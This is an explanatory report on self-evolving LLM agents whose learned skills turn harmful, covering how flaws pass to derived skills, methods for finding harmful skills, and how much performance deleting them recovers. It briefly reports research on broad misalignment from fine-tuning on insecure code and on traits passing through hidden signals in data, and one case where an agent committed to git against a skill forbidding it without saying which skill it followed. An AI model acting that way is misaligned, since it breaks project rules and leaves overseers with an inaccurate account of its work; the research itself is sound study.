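# Removing harmful learned skills and what was derived from them: how much performance is recovered

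## What is a learned skill, and how is one skill derived from another?

A learned skill is a reusable way of doing something that an AI system picked up from experience or training, rather than one its programmers wrote. Some learned skills turn out to be harmful, causing the system to fail at tasks it used to manage or to behave badly. Deleting a harmful skill may not be enough, because the system may have built other skills on it before anyone noticed the problem. How much performance recovers depends on what else is removed with the skill and on what counts as a full recovery.

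Most of the systems in this report are agents that run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that has learned to produce text, and an agent is a program that lets the model act over many steps by running commands, browsing websites or calling other software. The model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Weights normally stay fixed after release, so an agent with no other store of experience works out even its hundredth bug fix from scratch. Skills are meant to prevent this. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable module with four parts: a condition for when it applies, the instructions or code that do the work, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which the agent or another skill can call it. A skill differs from a tool, such as a web search, which is a single call with no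 decisions inside it, and from a memory, which records what happened but doesn't tell the agent how to act.

In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) found at least six senses of the word "skill", including code functions, short written lessons, folders of instructions with scripts attached, and small trained additions to a model's weights. For removal, the most important distinction is whether the skill is stored outside the model or in its weights. Skills outside the model are kept in a *skill pool*, a collection of instructions or code that the agent has written from its own experience and consults on later tasks. Anyone with access to the pool can read an entry and delete it. When a skill is in the weights, testers can only infer it from the model's behaviour, and changing it usually requires more training.

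A skill stored as text can also end up in the model's weights. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes hybrid systems that collect experience as text and periodically train it into the weights. Deleting the text after training leaves the trained copy in the weights.

### The loop of a self-evolving agent

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving when its own actions and feedback update something it will reuse later, whether weights, memory entries, tools or skills. With a skill pool, this loop runs as follows.

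1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks. Each attempt leaves a trajectory, a record of what the agent did and what happened.
2. A model, often the same one, reads the trajectories and distils them into short instructions or programs.
3. The agent adds these new skills to the pool.
4. On the next batch of tasks the agent consults the pool, either all of it or the few entries that best match the task, and the cycle starts again.

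The early model for this design is Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had the LLM GPT-4 write a small program for each new task, run it in the game and rewrite it after errors, for up to four rounds. The program entered the library only if a second instance of GPT-4 judged that it had done its job. For the next task, Voyager added the five most relevant stored programs to the prompt. The prompt also included an instruction to keep functions generic, because more complex functions would later build on them. Voyager was thus designed to derive new skills from old ones, and this seems to have helped. In a fresh game world, it made a diamond pickaxe in all three tries, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three tries and needed 36 rounds.

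Later results are more mixed. In *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 11 models built up skills over 166 workplace tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 62.7% of the tasks without a skill pool and 71.1% with one, but GPT 5.3 Codex fell from 52.4% to 46.4%, so the skills an agent writes can evidently make it perform worse.

### How a flaw passes from skill to skill

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, put the loop into a formula. Let $M_r$ be the pool after round $r$ and $S_r$ the skills that the agent writes in that round. If every new skill goes in without a check, then

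$$M_r = M_{r-1} \cup S_r, \qquad S_r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid M_{r-1})$$

In the left half, the new pool is the old pool plus the new skills. The distillation process $\pi$ produces those skills given the old pool, as shown in the right half. $S_1$ therefore depends on the starting pool $M_0$, $S_2$ depends on $M_0$ and $S_1$, and $S_3$ depends on $M_0$, $S_1$ and $S_2$. A mistake in $S_1$ can reach $S_3$ directly or through $S_2$, and it stays in the pool because the loop only adds skills.

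Suppose an office agent starts with an empty skill pool and spends its first round on American spreadsheets. It writes skill A: "Dates in spreadsheets put the month first, so read 03/04 as 4 March." In round two, while it can see A, it writes two more skills. Skill B merges monthly sales reports and includes a step that reads every date month-first. Skill C sends reminders for overdue invoices. It matches payments to invoices well, but then counts the days since each invoice date, again reading the month first. Then files arrive from the London office, where 03/04 means 3 April. B records April sales under March, and C sends reminders to customers who do not owe anything yet.

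Here A is the *source skill*, B and C are its *descendants*, and the three together are the *lineage*. If somebody traces the misread dates to A and deletes it, B and C will still misread dates, because their own text contains the month-first rule and doesn't mention A. A skill written in round three can then inherit the rule from either one. Shang and colleagues report a similar case from a real agent. It wrote a skill for resolving conflicts in git, a system for tracking versions of code, and one round later derived two more from it, for merging and for rebasing. Both were still in the pool after the first was gone.

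If a new skill B is a program that calls an old skill A by name, as one function calls another, deleting A visibly breaks B, and correcting A also corrects B. The difficult cases are those where B contains a copy of A's content, because deleting or correcting A leaves that copy unchanged.

A flaw can also get through when the model that writes the new skill never sees the old one. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe the route: the agent follows a faulty rule while it works, its trajectory fills up with the resulting mistakes, and a later round of distillation reads the trajectory and infers the same rule afresh. They call this error reproduction. To track it they give every trajectory $m$ a parent set $P(m)$, the stored skills that were in the agent's context during that run. A new skill $s$ that the agent writes from a set of trajectories $H$ then has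 the parents

$$P(s) = \bigcup_{m \in H} P(m)$$

and the descendants of a skill are everything one can reach by following these links forward. Deleting a parent changes neither its descendants nor the old trajectories, so the flaw has two places to come back from.

It is less clear how often harmful skills pass their faults on to the skills derived from them. Wang and colleagues flagged a skill as suspect when the agent's success rate was at least five points lower in episodes that retrieved it than in the rest. In most of the six settings, skills with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves, by 55 percentage points in the most extreme case. The parent's faults could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that parent and child are both retrieved for hard tasks. Without group sizes, we also can't judge how reliable the gap is.

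There is better evidence that bad records spoil later work. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task resembles a stored one, agents tend to produce much the same output as last time, whether it was right or wrong. An agent for querying hospital records answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 correct examples, but 13.0% when it also stored every attempt of its own. For skills themselves, Zhao and colleagues observed that once an incorrect skill enters the pool, later tasks often inherit its flaw, though the paper doesn't report how often.

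The discussion so far has assumed that we can tell which skills descend from which. Shang and colleagues count a skill as a descendant if its distillation context contained the source. Since their agent works with the whole pool in context, that includes every skill from every later round. The pool grew from 35 skills in the first round to 179 in the fifth, so each first-round skill has 144 descendants, most of which it presumably did not influence. A narrower definition would count only the skills that the source helped to produce. Identifying those requires *provenance*, a record of what each skill was made from, which Shang and colleagues say existing skill libraries do not keep. Even a good record of what was in context cannot establish what had an influence.

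### What "derived" means for weights

Inside a model, a derived skill can mean two different things. One is new behaviour in the same model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned finished models (trained them further) on a small, specialised data set of insecure code. The models then showed a broad range of worrying behaviour unrelated to coding. It makes sense to call that behaviour a descendant of the coding skill, because the same training produced both. But nobody can list the descendants one by one, as in a skill pool, and according to Nature Asia's summary of the research, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from task to task.

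A new model can also be derived from an existing one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models that people share on the platform Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it was made by taking another model's weights and training them further, storing them at lower precision or merging them with other weights. Reusing only the architecture or the code does not count. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) shows that a fine-tuned model retains its parent's fit to the parent's training examples, and uses this to reconstruct family trees of models without looking at any weights.

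A definition based on weights misses models that learn from another model's output. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between different ones. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the student acquires the trait only sometimes, and its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.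 If the effect is real even some of the time, withdrawing a harmful model and every model built on its weights could still leave in use a model that acquired the harmful skill from its output.

### Four remedies and the recovered share

Back in the office, there are four things one could do about the dates.

- *Source-only removal* deletes A and leaves B and C in place.
- *Lineage removal* deletes A, B and C, and so throws out C's perfectly good method for matching payments, a loss known as *over-deletion*.
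- *Repair* keeps B and C but rebuilds their date steps from sound material.
- *Restoring an earlier version* puts the whole pool back to its state before A, at the price of everything the agent has learned since.

Current practice tends to change one skill at a time. Li sorts the ways of changing a skill library into ten operations. These include pruning and refining a skill, but none removes a skill together with the skills derived from it. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that an isolated edit can leave erroneous or conflicting guidance in other skills.

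To compare remedies one needs a common measure. The *recovered share* is the performance that a remedy regains, divided by the performance that was lost:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after remedy} - \text{damaged score}}{\text{reference score} - \text{damaged score}}$$

Recovery is 0% if the remedy does nothing and 100% if the score returns to the reference, so it depends on which reference is chosen. Say the office agent solves 40 of 100 test tasks with no skills. It solves 60 with its skill pool, 30 once the date rule has spread, and 39 after a remedy. A second copy of the agent, which went through the same rounds but never wrote skill A, ends at 75.

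| Reference | Reference score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Past peak | 60 | 9 / 30 = 30% |
| No skills | 40 | 9 / 10 = 90% |
| Run that never met the harmful skill | 75 | 9 / 45 = 20% |

The remedy is the same in every row, but it looks like a near-complete success in some and a near-failure in others. The no-skills reference is the least demanding, since emptying the entire pool would score 100% on it. Comparing with the past peak shows whether the agent is as good as it once was, but the peak is the best of several noisy scores, so it probably overstates the agent's earlier ability a little. It also leaves out what the agent would have gone on to learn. The run without the harmful skill comes closest to measuring how much the skill hurt performance. It is also the hardest to get, because somebody has to run the agent a second time, and the two runs will differ in more than one skill.

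The experiment by Shang and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Their agent peaked at 62.3% and fell to 50.0%. With only three general-purpose, hand-written skills it scored 46%, so against that baseline the damaged agent had lost nothing, and the formula divides by a negative number. Their closest approximation to a clean run is an agent whose new skills had to pass checks before use, which reached 72%. The comparison is rough because those checks also kept out many other skills, leaving a pool of 37 instead of 179. Deleting the harmful sources gained 1.7 points, which is 14% of the loss measured from the peak and 8% of the loss measured from the run with checks.

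## How is a harmful skill identified?

A drop in an agent's score gives few clues about which skill, if any, caused it. Shang and colleagues' agent had 179 skills in its pool by the end of its decline. The cause could have been one bad skill, two skills that conflict, or the sheer number of skills available to the agent.

### Three kinds of harm

Shang and colleagues start from the *gain* of adding a set of skills $A$ to a pool $M$. If $R(M, \tau)$ is the agent's success rate on task $\tau$ with pool $M$, the gain is

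$$g(A, \tau) = R(M \cup A, \tau) - R(M, \tau)$$

A skill $s$ does *individual harm* on a task if adding it by itself lowers the success rate, so that $g(\{s\}, \tau) < 0$. Two skills do *combinatorial harm* if neither lowers the success rate by itself but the pair does:

$$g(\{a\}, \tau) \ge 0, \quad g(\{b\}, \tau) \ge 0, \quad g(\{a, b\}, \tau) < 0$$

*Pool-level harm* comes from the number of skills. As the pool grows, the agent picks wrong skills more often and overlooks useful ones, even if every skill works well on the tasks it was written for. Shang and colleagues describe a similar category, in which performance rises and then falls as the pool grows, but they trace the fall to individual and combinatorial harm.

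*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains a clear case of individual harm. Six models rewrote expert skills thirty times without any feedback. On a set of medical calculations, the models averaged 89.7% with the expert's skills, 81.1% with no skills, and 78.7% with the thirtieth rewrite, so they would have done better with no skill than with the final rewrite.

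Reading through the pool does not reliably reveal harmful skills, because most of them look relevant. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) traced each of 125 failed tasks to a particular skill. In 86 of them, a skill on the right topic led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong or leave it out. In another 182 cases, the agent still finished the task but took longer and used more tokens (the units of text a model processes), with at least one of the two more than doubling.

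Harm that comes from combining skills can be even harder to see. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a project with a skill for saving handoff notes that forbids any change to the project's git history. They added a second skill for the same job. The agent used the new one, committed the work to git and didn't mention which skill it had followed. It completed the task either way, so a test that only counts completed tasks would miss the problem. Across 312 pairs of similar skills, adding the second skill reduced use of the first by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points when the added skill was unrelated, and task completion did not fall.

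Other conflicts do show up in the score. In *SkillFusion* (2026), an agent solved 82.3% of 164 programming tasks with a single skill. Its success rate fell to 71.6% with skills that contradicted each other, 75.8% with redundant skills and 77.6% with skills that had competing preferences. With all three problems at once, it fell to 63.1%. This loss of 19.2 percentage points is smaller than the 21.9 points that the separate losses add up to, so adding up the harm from each problem does not give the total harm from a pool of skills.

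### Skill shadowing and context overhead

A large pool of skills could hurt an agent in two ways. In *skill shadowing*, the other skills cause the agent to pick a wrong skill, or none, instead of the useful one. In *context overhead*, the agent picks the right skill but performs worse because the list of skills lengthens its prompt. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, tried to measure the two separately.

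They used SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with hand-picked skills, and kept 38 combinations of task and model in which those skills raised the pass rate by at least four points. The agent first worked with only the useful skills, then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills that included them. It saw names and descriptions, and had to open a skill to read the rest. Song and Wei sorted the runs by what the agent opened: only useful skills, at least one other skill, or nothing. Let $\pi_E$ be the share of runs with outcome $E$ and $\rho_E$ the pass rate in those runs, with a star for the runs that had only the useful skills to choose from. The total drop in the pass rate is then

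$$\Delta = \underbrace{\sum_E \pi^*_E\,(\rho^*_E - \rho_E)}_{\text{context overhead}} + \underbrace{\sum_E (\pi^*_E - \pi_E)\,\rho_E}_{\text{shadowing}}$$

The left sum keeps the agent's choices fixed and lets the pass rates change. The right sum does the reverse.

With 202 skills, the pass rate fell by 21 points. Song and Wei attribute 14 of those points to shadowing and 7 to context overhead. The share of runs in which the agent opened only useful skills fell from 88.0% to 52.6%. Song and Wei conclude that choosing the wrong skill is the main problem and that context overhead is indistinguishable from zero. However, context overhead could still have a larger effect than the 14 points attributed to shadowing, because its 95% interval runs from −13 to +25 points.

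There is good evidence of shadowing for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not much for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku mostly stopped opening skills, and shadowing accounted for 17 of its 26 lost points. Sonnet kept opening skills, though more often the wrong ones. Shadowing accounted for only 4 of its 15 lost points, and neither effect was clearly different from zero.

Shadowing makes it hard to identify a harmful skill, because a skill that displaces better ones on one task may be useful on others. In a task about counting coins in a Mario video, the agent kept choosing a skill for extracting video frames over the ones that would have helped. That skill came from two other tasks, one of them about counting pedestrians. Deleting it might fix the coin task but hurt performance on the other two. Better search doesn't automatically solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026)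 found that skills ranked as more relevant to a task were not necessarily more useful on it.

### Running the same tasks with and without a skill

The simplest test for individual harm is to run the same tasks twice, once with the skill and once without, and keep everything else the same. *SkillAudit* (2026) did this for 226 popular skills. For each skill, an LLM wrote three tasks based on the skill's own instructions, and an LLM judge marked both runs against the same checklist. If the agent passes $n_{\text{with}}$ of $N$ items with the skill and $n_{\text{without}}$ without it, the pass-rate gain is

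$$\text{PRG} = \frac{n_{\text{with}} - n_{\text{without}}}{N}$$

The average gain was positive in all six combinations of model and agent software, from 13.0 to 24.8 points, and it was smaller where the agent already did well without help. But architecture and engineering skills raised scores in five of the combinations and lowered them by 12.3 points in the sixth, so a skill that helps one model can evidently hurt another. The choice of tasks also favors the skills, because the tasks test what each skill offers and the agent lacks. They would not detect a skill that lowers performance only on unrelated tasks.

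What the agent has in place of the skill also matters. Dong and colleagues compared each run with a run that had no skill or a different one. In 38 of their 125 failures, the agent succeeded with no skill, and in the other 87 it succeeded with a different skill. Those 87 cases show that a better skill existed, but not that deleting the bad one would have been enough.

Noise can also make a skill look harmful, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Shang and colleagues test new skills on 14 tasks, so a single task that flips by chance moves the score by about seven points. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It tests each skill on ten programming tasks and calls the skill harmful only if the average difference is negative and a sign-flip test gives $p < 0.05$. If a skill has no effect, each of the ten differences could just as easily have had the opposite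 sign. The test considers all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to assign the signs, and the $p$-value is the share of them that give an average at least as far from zero as the real one.

Finer scoring also helps identify harmful skills. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) compared 1,946 pairs of runs and found substantial gains and losses among pairs whose pass or fail result had not changed. When there is no answer key, *SelfEvoSkill* (2026) compares the agent's tool calls, decisions and files in the two runs and checks them against the task's explicit requirements.

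One can also test a skill alone or alongside others. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) does both and calls the difference the "routing premium". If a skill helps when it is the only one available but not when there are others, its instructions are probably sound but the agent fails to find them, and rewriting its description may be better than deleting it.

Replays cost money, so it makes sense to shortlist skills first. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) does this from existing logs, using signs such as a skill's failure rate or a missing check on its output, with almost no extra model calls. However, a high failure rate may only mean that the agent uses the skill on hard tasks, as with the flagged skills in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

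### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

*Leave-one-out* starts from the full pool $B$ and removes one skill at a time. If $V(B)$ is the agent's score with that pool, the contribution of skill $s$ is

$$\Delta_s = V(B) - V(B \setminus \{s\})$$

A negative value means that the agent does better without the skill. Leave-one-out catches some conflicts that testing each skill alone would miss, but it can fail badly when several skills share a flaw. For example, the office agent's skills A and B both contain the month-first rule. If only one is removed, the agent still misreads the London dates because it uses the other. Leave-one-out therefore gives both skills a contribution of zero, although the agent might read the dates correctly if both were removed. This is a serious weakness here because a source and its descendants often share a flaw.

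The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging over every order in which one could add the skills:

$$\phi_s = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders } o} \big[ V(P_{s,o} \cup \{s\}) - V(P_{s,o}) \big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of skills and $P_{s,o}$ is the set of skills that come before $s$ in order $o$. Whichever of A and B comes first gets the blame for the misread dates, so averaging over the orders splits the blame between them.

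Suppose the office agent now has three different skills. X converts foreign invoices to dollars when the agent saves them. Y converts amounts to dollars when the agent builds a report. Z groups invoices by customer. X and Y each work fine alone, but together they convert the same amount twice. The agent gets these scores on ten tasks.

| Skills present | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| X alone, Y alone or Z alone | 6 |
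| X and Z, or Y and Z | 7 |
| X and Y | 3 |
| All three | 4 |

If we test each skill alone, all three pass with a gain of 1. Leave-one-out gives X and Y a contribution of −3 each, and Z +1. The Shapley value averages a skill's contribution over the six orders in which the skills can be added. X adds 1 in the three orders where it comes before Y and subtracts 3 in the three where it comes after, so its value is −1. Y also gets −1, and Z gets +1.

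Both methods detect the conflict, but we can't tell from either how to resolve it. If we delete every skill with a negative value, we remove both X and Y, and the agent solves 6 tasks. If we delete only X, the agent solves 7, and Y's contribution becomes positive. A single number per skill can't represent that we should keep either X or Y, but not both. It is safer to delete one skill and test again before deciding about the next.

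Each set of skills needs a run on every task, so the number of runs depends on how many different sets one has to try. The last column uses the size of Shang and colleagues' final pool and their 14 test tasks, with no repeats.

| Test | Sets for $n$ skills | Runs: 3 skills, 10 tasks | Runs: 179 skills, 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill alone | $n + 1$ | 40 | 2,520 |
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 40 | 2,520 |
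| Each skill and every pair | $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ | 70 | 225,554 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 80 | about $10^{55}$ |

Exact Shapley values require too many runs for a real pool, so researchers estimate them by sampling. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, do this for the rules and scripts inside a single skill, but the arithmetic is the same for a pool. They add the parts one by one in a random order, which gives one measurement for every part. With 50 parts, 40 tasks and 10 orders, tested in two ways, this takes 40,800 runs. They cut the number more than tenfold by using only eight tasks per order and stopping once the score is close to that of the complete skill. They compare scores with and without a part on the same eight tasks, so that they don't mistake a difference in task difficulty for an effect of the part.

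### A skill that helps in one domain and not in another

The tests described so far measure a skill's contribution once. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, measured the same skills in different pools and on different kinds of task. Their agent answers questions from memory, and its skills tell it what to write down. On questions about long conversations, a skill called "insert", which stores new facts, contributed 8.4 points by leave-one-out. When one particular partner skill was removed, its contribution fell to 1.8 points.

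They then moved the pool to HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from several documents. "Insert" contributed −3.5 points there, but the 95% interval includes zero, so this result alone doesn't prove that the skill did harm. With 314 questions, the test could only detect effects of about four points or more. Even on the original task, "insert" was the only one of eight skills whose contribution was clearly different from zero.

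A second experiment gives stronger evidence that something in the transferred pools was harmful. Zhao and colleagues hid skills whenever doing so brought the agent's stored memories closer in meaning to the new questions, a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. This improved the HotpotQA score for all six pools they tried, by 2.1 to 8.6 points. The method hid "insert" in five of the six, usually along with other skills, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from hiding "insert".

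They also found that full Shapley values take too much computation to calculate each time the agent considers a new skill. They instead remove random groups of skills and divide the loss by the size of the group. Unlike leave-one-out, this can remove two skills that share a flaw at the same time.

### Hiding skills task by task

A skill that is harmful only on some tasks could be hidden for those tasks and kept in the pool. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, tested this on AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps such as email, shopping and payments. They drew 12 random subsets from GPT-5.1's library of 103 skills, including each skill with a probability of 40%, and ran each subset on 15 tasks, for 180 runs. They measured each skill's effect on each task as the success rate with the skill minus the rate without it. For a new task, they predicted each skill's effect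 by averaging its effects on the eight most similar tasks already tested, and hid any skill with a predicted effect below −10 points.

One skill tells the agent to check that names in notes match its contacts before it requests a payment. Its estimated effect was +50 points on a task about shared expenses, where names were ambiguous, and −67 on a task that involved only one app. Its average effect was −3 points, which is too small to reveal the harm on the second task.

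Hiding skills task by task raised GPT-5.1's success rate by 7.5 points, from 69.9% to 77.4%. Wang and colleagues had earlier reorganised the library once for all tasks, which added only 2.0 points. They conclude that matching skills to tasks matters more than removing bad skills globally. The reorganisation split skills with mixed effects, merged near-duplicates and retired skills whose average effect was close to zero. I would read the comparison more narrowly, because the experiment did not test deleting the skills with the worst average effects.

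The claim that over 90% of the skills help on some tasks and hurt on others is also uncertain, because with only 12 subsets, a skill with no effect would almost always show as much variation by chance, as the paper's appendix reports. A control experiment gives better evidence that the predictions contain some real information, even if the figures for individual skills are unreliable. When Wang and colleagues instead hid the skills with the best predicted effects, performance fell by 4.7 points.

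### What this means for removal

Whether a skill is harmful depends on the task, the model and the other skills in the pool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about removal tests in general, that the result holds for the configuration tested. A judgment about a skill can therefore become outdated when the pool changes, including when another skill is deleted.

Deleting a skill outright makes sense when it does harm on nearly every task where the agent might use it, but there may be few such skills. On AppWorld's harder test set, Wang and colleagues' method hid an average of 5.5 skills per task when it was active, but it hid only two skills on more than 80% of those tasks. When two skills conflict, deleting one is enough, and it may be possible to keep both. When Yan and colleagues blocked the agent's first attempt to open the unwanted skill, the agent switched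 to the right one in 96% of cases.

In a self-evolving agent with a growing pool of skills, however, a skill that is hidden only on some tasks can still pass its flaw to skills derived from it. Wang and colleagues did not face this problem because they worked with a fixed library, where a hidden skill can do no further damage on the task it is hidden from.

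## How much performance returns when the source is deleted, and how much when its descendants go too?

Shang and colleagues let an agent add skills for five rounds without checking any of them, and its score rose and then fell. They then tested both remedies on the same damaged skill pool. Deleting the harmful sources recovered 14% of the lost performance, and deleting their descendants as well recovered 54%. Shang and colleagues conclude that no removal after the fact can recover the other 46%. Their measurements are much less certain than these figures suggest. The conclusion is also too strong, because the damaged pool still contained every skill from the agent's best round.

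### Five rounds without checks

The agent worked on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 tasks such as repairing a git repository or recovering the password of a locked archive. An agent carries out each task by typing commands on a sandboxed computer, and a script then runs tests on that computer. According to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an agent must pass every test to get any credit for a task.

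Shang and colleagues kept 25 tasks for final testing and 14 for a version of the agent that checks its new skills. The agent learned from the remaining 50. In each round, it used the language model Hy3 to attempt every task three times, then wrote new skills.

With 35 skills from the first round, the agent solved 48% of the 50 tasks. Its score rose to 60% with 68 skills and 62% with 105, then fell to 52% with 141 and 50% with 179. The agent had written its skills from these same 50 tasks, so it later got worse at tasks it had already practised many times.

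Although the final pool was harmful on Terminal-Bench, it helped on 200 shorter tasks in which the agent turns an English instruction into a single shell command. Shang and colleagues report a score of 65.5% on these tasks with the pool's 179 skills, compared with 57.5% with the three hand-written skills. They suggest that short tasks use few skills, so errors have less chance to build up. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a skill library that nobody pruned or merged also improved performance, by 2.1% on average over having no skills.

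### What each deletion brought back

After the fifth round, Shang and colleagues deleted eight skills they had identified as harmful sources, which left 171. In a separate test, they deleted the eight sources and all their descendants. They call the second remedy an oracle because it relies on provenance that real skill libraries lack.

| Pool | Score | Points regained | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
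| After round 5 | 50.0% | – | 0% |
| Eight sources deleted | 51.7% | 1.7 | 14% |
| Sources and descendants deleted | 56.7% | 6.7 | 54% |
| Peak | 62.3% | 12.3 | 100% |

These shares are percentages of the loss measured from the peak score. Shang and colleagues give 17% for source-only removal because they rounded the scores before dividing 2 by 12. The oracle didn't regain 5.6 points, or 46% of the loss.

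The paper divides the loss into three parts. It attributes the first 1.7 points to individual harm, done by the eight sources themselves, and the next 5.0 to combinatorial harm, which arises when skills conflict. It calls the last 5.6 irrecoverable. The experiment doesn't support the "combinatorial" label. A descendant that has copied a faulty rule can do harm on its own, as skill B does when it files April sales under March. Finding out whether the descendants did harm singly or together would require testing them both ways, which the two deletions don't do.

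Damage can remain when only the source skill is deleted. In the paper's example, the agent wrote a git-conflict skill in round three and derived merging and rebasing skills from it in round four. After the git-conflict skill was deleted, the agent still had the derived skills and kept failing four of the seven git-related tasks among the 25 test tasks.

This shows that descendants can remain after their source is deleted, but not how much harm they did. To measure that, we would need to know how many of the seven tasks the agent failed before it had any of these skills, and how many it failed once all three were gone. Shang and colleagues report neither. Seven git tasks out of 25 is also surprisingly many. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, list all 89 tasks by name, and only five of the names contain "git", with perhaps one more task about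 merging. The seven probably include tasks where git plays a minor part, and advice about merging may not matter much in those.

*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) provides independent evidence that deleted content can survive in material derived from it, though it tested whether agents could still reveal a deleted record, not how well they performed. A single direct question recovered the content in about two thirds of cases when the agent had a hierarchical memory, which retained material derived from the record, and in no cases when the memory was flat. It is therefore quite plausible that a deleted skill persists in its descendants, but how much of the agent's lost performance this accounts for is still an open question.

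### How much could be noise?

Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, so deleting the sources gained the agent about one task. Shang and colleagues report percentage scores separately for 2 easy, 31 medium and 17 hard tasks. Converted back into whole tasks, these scores show that the agent gained one medium task and no hard ones from deleting the eight sources.

The same conversion reveals a discrepancy in the rounds before.

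| Pool | Skills | Reported score | Easy + medium + hard tasks solved | Recomputed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 35 | 48% | 2 + 15 + 7 = 24 | 48% |
| Round 2 | 68 | 60% | 2 + 20 + 9 = 31 | 62% |
| Round 3 | 105 | 62% | 2 + 20 + 8 = 30 | 60% |
| Round 4 | 141 | 52% | 2 + 16 + 8 = 26 | 52% |
| Round 5 | 179 | 50% | 2 + 17 + 6 = 25 | 50% |
| Sources deleted | 171 | 52% | 2 + 18 + 6 = 26 | 52% |

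The order of rounds two and three is reversed, and the difference is too large to be a rounding error. The tier sizes are probably right, because they match the proportions of the full benchmark, which Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists as 4 easy, 55 medium and 30 hard tasks. Most likely somebody swapped two figures. If the mistake is in the totals, the agent peaked in round two with 68 skills, not in round three with 105. The peak is still about 62%, so the recovered shares don't change, but the decline would have started earlier and with a much smaller pool of skills.

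The reported scores of 62.3% and 51.7% are also puzzling, because neither is possible with three attempts at each of 50 tasks. With 150 attempts, the nearest possible scores are 62.0% and 62.7% for the first, and 51.3% and 52.0% for the second. The figures could be right if some attempts weren't counted, but Shang and colleagues don't mention leaving any out.

A bigger problem is that 50 tasks are too few to measure differences of this size. Shang and colleagues put 95% confidence bands about 30 points wide around their scores. For the final score of 50% on 50 tasks, we calculate a band from about 37% to 63%, which includes the peak. They acknowledge that they can't tell single rounds apart this way.

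Separate bands overstate the uncertainty a bit here, because the agent faced the same 50 tasks every time and some tasks are harder than others. A fairer comparison counts the tasks the agent lost and gained between the peak and the end. The net loss was six. If the agent lost six tasks and gained none, a sign test gives $p = 0.03$, meaning that a result at least this lopsided would occur 3% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. If it lost seven and gained one, $p$ is 0.07. Shang and colleagues don't report which tasks changed. Picking the best of five scores as the peak also makes the fall look larger.

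Another way to estimate the noise is to run an unchanged agent repeatedly. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Depending on the agent, the best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was around 1.5 points. With a tenth as many tasks, the noise should be about $\sqrt{10}$ times as large, or 4.7 points. Averaging three attempts per task reduces this to 2.7, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of

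$$\sqrt{2} \times 2.7 \approx 3.9 \text{ points}$$

This estimate is rough because it comes from other agents and another benchmark. By this estimate, the 12.3-point fall is about three standard deviations and is probably real. The gain from deleting the source and its descendants is 1.7 standard deviations, and the gain from deleting only the source is less than half of one. The 5.0-point difference between these gains matters most for choosing between the two remedies, but it is only 1.3 standard deviations.

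A 95% interval for the source-only gain would therefore run from about −6 to +9 points, so deleting the eight sources may have achieved nothing or may have undone three quarters of the damage. This assumes that each score averages three attempts, but the whole numbers in the table look more like one result per task. In that case the noise could be larger, and even the fall would be less than two standard deviations. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) also found that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of 500 tasks, or 4,500 attempts. Shang and colleagues had 150.

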